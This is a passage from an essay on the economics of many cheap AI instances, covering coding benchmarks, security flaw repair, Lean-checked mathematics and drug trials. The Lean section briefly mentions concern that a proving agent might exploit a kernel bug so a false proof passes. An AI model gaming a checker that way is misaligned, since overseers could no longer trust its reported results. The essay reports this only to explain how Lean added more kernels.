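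chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 40% chance of completing a task that takes a person 40 hours, and it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks shorter than about seven hours.

The longest time horizon METR found for public models in November 2026 was 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best figure was about an hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

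The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

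*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the compiler, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. No one could write a C compiler in 12 hours, but METR's horizons cover only work that people can't easily split up. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the compiler could be divided this way because there were hundreds of tests to pass, so a team of agents could finish a project many times longer than any one agent's horizon.

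More instances help less with a task that cannot be split. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task, and on tasks close to its horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand attempts at each task would complete nearly all of the mixed group, raising the share of tasks completed from around half to around two-thirds, if something could pick out the successful attempts. A thousand attempts might also produce a few successes too rare to appear in six, but the remaining tasks would need a better model.

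METR's standard tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. The November study added some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. The models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses other people's extrapolations, not METR's measurements, but it suggests that a project planner should not read "27 hours" as three days of any work an employee might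 do.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Most programming is changing existing programs. A program's maintainers, who look after it and decide which changes to accept, want each change to work, follow the program's conventions, leave unrelated code alone, and come with tests that would catch a mistake.

Cognition, which sells the AI programming agent Devin, built a benchmark around this standard. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experienced maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each one. They also listed the faults that would make them reject a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and every other change gets a score for overall quality.

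In October Cognition released a harder version with larger tasks, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The following month Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of changes that a maintainer would merge may be a good deal higher than these scores. No change can earn more than full marks, so a score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the changes had no disqualifying fault.

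Agents are often not thorough enough. For example, an agent may fix a bug where the instructions mention it but leave the same bug in similar code nearby. Benchmarks with very detailed instructions don't reveal this problem because they leave the agent little to work out.

For small repairs, a success rate of one half is good enough. The bug in the program with forty users costs them $300 a year, and an instance can attempt a fix for $5. If half of the attempts are acceptable, an acceptable fix takes two attempts on average, or $10 of computing. If the maintainer needs 15 minutes to judge each attempt, that adds half an hour of work, or $30 at $60 an hour. The total cost is $40, which leaves a net saving of $260 in the first year.

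The maintainer, though, is often a volunteer who gets none of the $260. A million such repairs would take 500,000 hours of maintainers' time, or half an hour each. Many maintainers would gladly spend half an hour on one repair, but popular programs attract far more proposals than obscure ones, and their maintainers are already short of time.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

While preparing its benchmark, Cognition had an agent audit the tasks, and the agent found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted. Someone at the company confirmed the flaw and reported it to the maintainers. This kind of search is easy to divide among many copies of an AI, because each can examine a different program or a different part of the same one. Many flaws have survived for years because nobody had time to look for them.

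In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, offering its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview to organisations responsible for widely used software so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything as capable.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, repaired it and released the repair, and the users have installed it. As a rough formula,

share of flaws closed = share found × share of those repaired × share of users who install the repair

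Suppose AI instances find 90% of the serious flaws in a program, the maintainers repair half of those, and 80% of users install the repairs. The repairs then protect the average user from 36% of the serious flaws. Finding every flaw would raise that share only to 40%. Repairing 90% of the known flaws instead of half would raise it to 65%.

Instances can also help with the repairs, but a bad security fix is worse than a bad cosmetic one. If an instance fixes a flaw in one place and misses the same flaw in nearby code, the maintainers may announce that the problem is solved while their users are still exposed.

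Confirming reports has strained volunteers the most. Many projects have offered bug bounties, which are cash rewards for reporting genuine security flaws. This worked while reports took effort to write, because few people would spend a day on one they expected the project to reject. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and AI can write a plausible report for ten cents. A thousand reports then cost $100, so the sender makes money even if only one of them is right. If a maintainer needs half an hour to reject each of the others, the project spends about 500 hours on false reports for every real flaw.

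The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program included in many other products, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports written with AI. Ending the reward removes the incentive to submit guesses, but it also means that people who did careful work are no longer paid.

Better models should produce fewer false reports, and a project can require every report to include an automated test. Maintainers would still have a long list of real flaws to repair. If a team can repair 20 flaws a month and receives 50 accurate reports, its backlog grows by 30 a month. To shorten the list, the project could pay another maintainer, since running more instances to look for flaws would only add to it.

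### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, finding and repairing the flaws was only part of the job. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October its developers released emergency repairs for two critical flaws that security researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

A repair to PHP protects a website only after its operators install it. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before site owners installed the repair. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left unprotected, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass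 attacks.

The emergency could have gone much worse, but after five days it is too soon to call it over. If half of the remaining sites install a repair each week, one in 16 is still exposed after four weeks, or 62,500 out of a million. An AI instance could install the repair on most of them in minutes, but only with the owner's permission, and a careful owner will first want to know that the new version won't break the site.

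### When attackers have instances too

Unlike Carlini's compiler project, security work has opponents, and cheaper instances help them too. A model that finds flaws for a maintainer can also find them for a criminal, so the benefit depends on whether maintainers can fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

Attackers have fewer steps to complete than defenders. They need only one flaw they can exploit, they don't need anyone's permission, and they usually lose little when an attempt fails. A maintainer has to deal with all the serious flaws, and a faulty repair can shut down a hospital's computers. If cheap instances cut the search for flaws from a month to an hour for both sides, defenders will still have nearly all the steps that take people weeks.

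Defenders can search a program for flaws before they release it, when no attacker has seen it. A good repair also removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, so thoroughly searching and repairing old code might leave attackers with fewer and fewer flaws to find. That would happen only if people remove old flaws faster than new code adds them, which is far from certain when a team of agents can write a million lines in a week.

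Much therefore depends on who owns the software. A company that runs its own web service can find a flaw, fix it and install the fix in one afternoon, so cheap instances probably help it more than they help its attackers. The maker of a hospital scanner has to test the fix and then wait for each hospital to take the machine out of use. Some old programs have no maintainer. An instance could write a fix for almost nothing, but nobody would have the authority to publish it under the program's name, and users would have little reason to install a stranger's version.

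## Attempting thousands of open mathematics problems

Mathematics is close to the best case for cheap AI instances. A computer can check each step of a proof, and a proof covers every case, whereas a program that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, raw materials or permission. In autumn 2026, OpenAI gave one model thousands of unsolved problems, mostly with a single prompt each, while a mathematician at Anthropic worked with Claude on one famous problem, the Riemann hypothesis.

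### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to follow. Its users maintain Mathlib, a library of checked mathematics, and a new proof can build on anything in it. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), the mathematician Mitchell Taylor gives this library as the main reason for using Lean.

On paper, the proof that two even numbers have an even sum takes one line: 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). In Lean, the rule that justifies this step must also come from the library or follow from the axioms, the few basic assumptions on which everything else rests.

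A small program called the kernel checks all these steps, and Lean accepts no proof that fails this check, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. The check is the same whether the proof came from a professor or from an AI model's thousandth guess. It also takes very little compute. One kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

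Kernels can have bugs, and AI agents found several in 2026. Some users worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past several of them. One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

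Lean, like any proof checker, can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement" (*Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean Language Reference). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

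That mistake is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If "for every n" became "for some n", a proof for n = 3 would be enough, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

A specialist can usually check a short statement by reading it, but some statements depend on many definitions. In autumn 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones.

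### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, each about one problem (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

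The model therefore made progress on about 9% of the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of all the problems.

One of the results concerns equations such as y² = x³ − 2. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions stayed open until the model produced a 62-page proof that no such algorithm exists for them either. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Attempting many problems together allows proofs to build on each other, but a mistake in one can then undermine others. If each of the three proofs independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the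 chance that all three are correct is about 86%.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics.

Even a manuscript with Lean code may have an unchecked main result. According to Buzzard's post, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the same paper.

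### The cost of a correct result

If a share p of attempts succeed, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one success. At 9.3%, that is almost 11 attempts. When each attempt produces something that has to be checked,

expected cost per correct result = (cost of an attempt + cost of a check) / success rate

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each published result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Suppose that every attempt, successful or not, costs $500, that a computer check costs $1, and that a referee (an expert who reads the proof line by line) needs 20 hours at $100 an hour. The last row shows a much lower success rate.

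| Cost of an attempt | Success rate | Cost per correct result, computer check | Cost per correct result, referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 9.3% | $5,400 | $26,900 |
| $5 | 9.3% | $65 | $21,600 |
| $5 | 0.1% | $6,000 | $2 million |

When attempts become a hundred times cheaper, the computer-checked result becomes about 80 times cheaper, but the refereed one becomes only 20% cheaper. A project that fails 999 times out of 1,000 is still practical if a computer checks the attempts, but if experts referee them, each success takes 20,000 hours of their time.

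These figures are too high if the model reports when it is stuck, because nobody has to check abandoned attempts. The figures for the computer check are too low if someone first has to translate an ordinary proof into Lean. AI models now do much of that translation, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that this ability was changing mathematics.

A referee can also mistakenly accept wrong proofs, and as with false alarms in the search for terrorists, these mistakes matter more when successes are rare. A referee might accept every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones. About two-thirds of the accepted proofs would then be correct if 9.3% of attempts succeed, but only 2% would be if 0.1% succeed. A kernel avoids this problem because it hardly ever accepts a wrong proof.

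The formula also shows why developers should publish their failures. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, put the cost of the tokens needed to find its ten solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each solution, and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how often it had spent as much and found nothing. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. If both the rumour and Willison's reading are right, the tokens cost about $100,000 per problem solved.

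For the October release, OpenAI did give the number of problems, but it published its prompts for only ten results. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that outsiders knew nothing about the procedure or the training. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check the answers. The distinction hardly matters for mathematics, but it matters a great deal to anyone who expects a 9% yield in a field with no comparable way to check answers.

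### One long effort on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and equals zero at infinitely many of them. The hypothesis states that all these zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2.

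The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below x can stray from its predicted value. OpenAI's October release included a weaker theorem, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. It limits the error to roughly x^(7/8), whereas the full hypothesis limits it to roughly x^(1/2). For primes below 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, those limits are about 100 trillion and 100 million. Before October nobody had been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

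On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note and Lean code, but no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, which would take someone reading a line every five seconds, eight hours a day, nearly 12 working years to finish.

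Mathematicians certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how. Experts had already written the hypothesis into Mathlib and vetted it, so nobody had to work out what the statement meant. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's exactly, and several kernels, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

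The mathematician Michael Rubinstein separately checked all 175,187 files on university computers and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The theorems also include the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. A version of only 76,000 lines followed five days after the first release, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too. A person reading a line every five seconds could finish it in less than three weeks.

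Alpöge, a specialist, chose the direction, at least early on. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), he describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

### Many short attempts or one long one

Running more short attempts at a problem helps if each has a reasonable chance of success. If each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving the problem, a thousand attempts have about a 63% chance of solving it. If each has a one-in-a-billion chance, a thousand attempts have about a one-in-a-million chance.

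An agent can do much better on a long proof when it can keep what it has already proved. Suppose a proof needs 20 intermediate results, and the agent has an even chance of finding each one on any attempt. If it has to get all 20 right in one run, it will succeed about once in a million runs. If Lean checks each result as it arrives, the agent can save the correct ones and retry only those that failed, which will take about 40 attempts at individual results in total. This assumes that somebody already knows which 20 results to aim for. On a famous problem, choosing them may be the hardest part, and it is where a specialist's guidance is likely to help most.

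OpenAI's own release is further evidence of this. The company said that its most celebrated result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, had not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing. The short attempts produced a very large number of results across most of mathematics, including many that specialists had wanted for decades, but the strongest theorems about the zeta function came from longer attempts.

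Two cases can't establish a general rule. They also don't show which method produces more mathematics for the money, since that comparison would have to include Alpöge's time and every failed approach. A sensible project would probably use both methods, starting with a short attempt at every problem and then making long efforts on the few that matter most.

### Choosing, refereeing and explaining

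OpenAI could try 4,000 problems only because mathematicians had posed them. A computer could generate and prove millions of new theorems, but most would be uninteresting, and Lean can check only whether a theorem is true, not whether it is important. Epoch AI relies on mathematicians' opinions to decide which unsolved problems to include in its collection and how significant each one is (Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026)).

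Referees' time immediately became scarcer. About 400 of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean code. At 20 hours each, refereeing them would take one person four years of full-time work, and many are on subjects that only a handful of people know well enough to referee. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) complains that OpenAI produced the results and left everyone else to check them.

The same tools can reduce that burden. Taylor uses AI to translate his papers into Lean and has published instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can follow. If authors did this before submitting, referees could spend their time judging whether a result is interesting and well explained.

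Some enthusiasts want to go further and translate all of mathematics into Lean as soon as possible. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and five other experts in this work (2026) support the goal but oppose rushing it. They warn that a careless effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. For example, if an AI-written library defines a term slightly wrongly and thousands of later theorems use it, Lean's kernel will still accept them all, but none will mean quite what its readers think.

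Explaining a proof can take longer than checking it. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they said they looked forward to work that would help explain its ideas. Rubinstein has begun a guide with the help of three AI systems. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long, and its argument for the central inequality still depends on 13 assumptions, none of which it proves outright. These gaps don't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof has none, but mathematicians need to understand the method to use it on other problems.

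This is why the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly, but the improvement is too small to matter in practice. He nevertheless expects that if people came to understand the ideas in all 372 sets of results, they would find new things to do with them, some useful. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. Aaronson also mentions, without enthusiasm, the possibility of leaving the understanding to AI models as well.

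### Excitement and alarm

Many mathematicians were astonished. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a person who had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026). In *What I write about the day after* (2026), Olle Häggström called the release arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. He had spent years in the 1990s and early 2000s failing to solve some of the same problems.

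Others objected to the way OpenAI works, or to its doing the work at all. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied by imagining the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent him pages of remarkable formulas. The joke doesn't answer the complaint about who has to check the results, because Hardy chose to read Ramanujan's letters and had far fewer than 722 to read.

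Credit had already caused a dispute in August, when experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its earlier results. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio told Scientific American that a company that does high-level research should meet the same academic standards as everyone else (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it did meet them and would make small updates to the paper. Before the October release, it consulted an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and it promised better citations in future. More instances could search the literature for earlier work that a proof relies on, but they can't decide how much credit a company deserves for a theorem whose ideas came mostly from other people's papers.

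Graduate students may lose the most. A doctoral student needs an unsolved problem that a beginner can solve in a few years, and a model that settles hundreds of open problems in a few hours each is likely to solve many of these first. Catalini and his co-authors expect people to lose training when AI takes over junior work. If that happens in mathematics, fewer people will be able to referee a proof or pick a worthwhile problem.

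Many harder problems remain. The October release solved none of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. One of them is the Riemann hypothesis, and Alpöge's proof still lacked the institute's recognition on 25 November, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). A November 2026 Yam News report on the seven problems listed several as open, including P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, and the Hodge conjecture, on which OpenAI had published partial results. One attempt just to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. If an AI model proved that version, experts would have to read those lines to know what it had proved.

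## Developing new medicines

AI instances could read every paper about a disease and propose thousands of treatments for it, but the only way to find out whether a treatment works would still be to give it to people and wait. Laboratories would also have to make the drugs, patients would have to agree to take them, and a regulator would have to approve them.

### From target to approval

Researchers usually begin with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that helps cause a disease. They look for a compound that blocks or alters the target, then adjust it until it is potent, stable and easy to take. After safety tests in animals, the drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I tests which doses are safe, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to help patients. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment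 in a much larger group, and regulators base their decision mainly on that evidence.

According to Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, about 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed, and an average of 57.8% of phase III trials succeed. The table shows a ten-year path that fits those figures. Its other numbers are illustrative, and many drugs take longer.

| Stage | What takes the time | Years | Chance of passing |
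|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a drug | Thinking and laboratory work | 3.5 | – |
| Animal safety tests | Laboratory work | 1 | – |
| Phase I | Recruiting and observing volunteers | 1 | 60% |
| Phase II | Recruiting and observing patients | 1.5 | 32% |
| Phase III | Recruiting and observing many more patients | 2 | 58% |
| Review | The regulator's questions and decision | 1 | 90% |

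AI instances can do the thinking in the first row and much of the paperwork in the last. Costs rise steeply in the rows between, because each trial phase usually needs more participants than the one before. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, an article on an AI-designed medicine, puts the usual total cost of developing a drug at more than $2 billion. A phase III trial for the bone disease osteoporosis alone can cost $500 million to $1 billion.

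### If discovery took no time

Suppose AI instances cut the first stage from 3.5 years to nothing, which would mean designing a drug without any laboratory work. The other 6.5 years would remain, so the drug would reach patients only about 1.5 times as fast, no matter how many instances worked on it.

Now suppose that every stage is as slow as before, but AI designs better drugs, so 20% of those entering trials succeed instead of today's 10%. If each drug's trials cost $100 million on average, the trial cost per approved drug falls from $1 billion to $500 million. The real saving would probably be smaller, because most failures drop out before the expensive third phase. If, for example, trials cost $300 million for a drug that succeeds and $50 million for one that fails, the cost per approved drug falls by only a third, from $750 million with nine failures per success to $500 million with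 four.

Better design may still matter more than instant discovery. Suppose a company puts ten drugs a year into trials and gets one approved. If discovery becomes instant, the 35 drugs in its laboratories can start the later stages straight away, which yields three or four extra medicines. After that, the company gets one a year again unless it can pay for more trials. If better design doubles the success rate, the company gets an extra medicine every year, and fewer patients spend months taking something that doesn't work.

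### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's essay predicts that AI will compress the progress biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years, a forecast that Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* calls an inspiring vision. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than an AI that only analyses existing data.

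Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a neuron fire by shining a light on it. A small number of scientists made these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly and often with little money. Amodei concludes that skill was scarcer than equipment, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast.

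Ten years at ten times the usual rate would produce a century's worth of tools. But the track record of scientists who make more than one great discovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first discovery also brings them better laboratories and students. New tools also take time to lead to medicines. If everything after discovery still takes 6.5 years, only drugs designed in the first 3.5 years of the decade would reach patients before it ends.

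Amodei therefore also expects AI to shorten the later stages, by making trials cheaper or less necessary and by helping to set up places where trials involve less bureaucracy. Trials of different drugs can run at the same time. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that as AI designs better drugs, trials might take one year.

The covid-19 vaccines show that a new medicine can be developed quickly. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech took a vaccine from design to emergency authorisation in less than a year. They overlapped the trial phases and recruited more than 40,000 people. The virus was spreading so fast that 170 participants soon caught it, 162 of them in the placebo group. Few trials can produce such a clear result so quickly, because few medicines work that well against a disease that so many people are about to catch.

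### When the model of the disease is poor

Before a trial, researchers have to choose drugs using cells, animals and computer models that only partly resemble a sick person. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that this explains why the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though the industry's scientific tools improved enormously.

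Their explanation centres on predictive validity, the correlation between how well drugs work in a model of the disease and how well they work in patients. They calculate that a change of 0.1 in this correlation can outweigh a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates that researchers screen.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the drugs' scores in the model and their real quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of ρ (rho). If researchers pick the highest-scoring of N candidates, then

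expected quality of the chosen drug = ρ × m(N)

Here m(N) is the expected top score among N candidates. Both m(N) and the quality are measured in standard deviations above the average. The top score rises slowly, from 3.24 for a thousand candidates to 4.86 for a million. With ρ at 0.4, screening a million candidates instead of a thousand raises the chosen drug's expected quality from 1.3 to 1.9. Raising ρ to 0.6 also gives an expected quality of 1.9, with only a thousand candidates.

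A million AI instances could easily supply the extra candidates. Improving ρ is harder because it usually takes data from people. Teslo points out that most AI systems for drug development are trained mainly on data from cells and animals. Better AI would therefore need more small, early trials designed to study how a drug and a disease behave, and those trials take time.

Scannell and Bosley also suggest that the diseases still without good treatments tend to be the ones with poor disease models. Once a good model has led researchers to good treatments for a disease, they have less reason to keep studying that disease. If they are right, past success is a poor guide to how quickly AI could cure Alzheimer's disease.

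Quantity helps more at an earlier step, when chemists already know which properties they want. *DrugGym* simulated drug discovery programmes on a computer, each with enough money to make 200 molecules. When a scoring model assessed 20 molecules for every one the programme made, the programme's chance of success rose from 7% to 73%. Success meant completing the discovery stage, which did not include testing the drug in people.

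### More ideas than laboratories can test

Even with a good model of the disease, somebody has to make the candidate drugs and test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists from many fields in the United States and Britain about how AI was changing their work. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

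Roughly three-quarters of the 637 respondents reported that AI saved them time, an average of 6.9 hours a week, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) states that this average covers only the people who saved time. If everyone else saved nothing, the average for all respondents would be about five hours. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

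The survey relied on people's own estimates, and it may have included too many frequent AI users because it recruited through online panels. It also had no question about the quality of the untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that many are probably worth considering, but a laboratory that tests ten ideas a month gains little from another 90 unless it can tell which are the best. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing how plausible an idea is, what the test costs and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. About half of the scientists surveyed said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which is a worrying way to deal with the backlog if the best treatments come from unlikely ideas.

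Laboratories can automate some of the testing. In July the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory where AI designs proteins and machines make and test them. DeepTech reports that the laboratory plans to test more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. That is very fast for a laboratory, but at that rate, testing one protein from each of a million AI instances would take about 13 years. Anthropic has also built a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area.

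More machines would shorten the queue, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories mostly do certain kinds of chemistry and that experiments involving animals are much harder to automate. Automation also can't shorten the time a tumour takes to grow.

### Why trials take so long

Trials often have to be large because most patients would not have had the bad outcome anyway. Osteoporosis drugs are meant to prevent fractures, which are fairly rare even among people at high risk. A common rule of thumb for the size of such a trial is

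people in each group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of people who have a fracture, averaged over the two groups, and d is the difference between the groups. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If 4% of untreated patients have a fracture within three years and the drug reduces that to 3%, each group needs about 5,400 people, or 10,800 in all. Teslo gives 10,000 to 16,000 participants and three to five years as typical.

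Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed, and that a better drug does not make the experiment run faster. This is mostly right, but a more effective drug can be tested on fewer people. By the sample-size formula, a drug that cut fractures from 4% to 2% would need a trial of only about 2,300 people, which would be much quicker to fill.

A company can also shorten a trial by enrolling more patients. If the first drug works equally well from the first day, a one-year trial could detect its benefit, but it would need about 33,000 people because fewer fractures would happen in that time. It would also not show whether the drug stops working or begins to cause harm in the second and third years.

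Safety testing also requires a minimum number of participants. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, a company has to give the drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. In the smaller trial of the better drug, about 1,150 people take it, and the chance falls to 69%.

Osteoporosis is also a useful test of what better predictions alone would achieve. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of phase III trials for osteoporosis drugs succeed. But Teslo found only two drugs in late-stage development. Perfect predictions could prevent failures in the other 16% of trials, but a company would still have to spend at least $500 million to prove its drug works.

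A surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts how patients will do later, could shorten the wait for trial results. For example, bone density changes before fractures happen, and researchers can measure it in every participant. Evidence from cancer research suggests that surrogate endpoints also attract investment. Regulators accept them for about 92% of blood-cancer approvals but only about half of solid-tumour approvals, and a 2015 study that Teslo cites found 112% more private research investment in blood cancers.

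AI instances could search old trials for better surrogate endpoints if the companies that own the data share it. But a surrogate can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, assuming this would save lives, until a large trial found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo. Regulators are therefore slow to accept new surrogates. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to win acceptance for bone density. Scattered data, a lack of funding and an opaque official process delayed it more than the science did.

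### Recruitment and regulation

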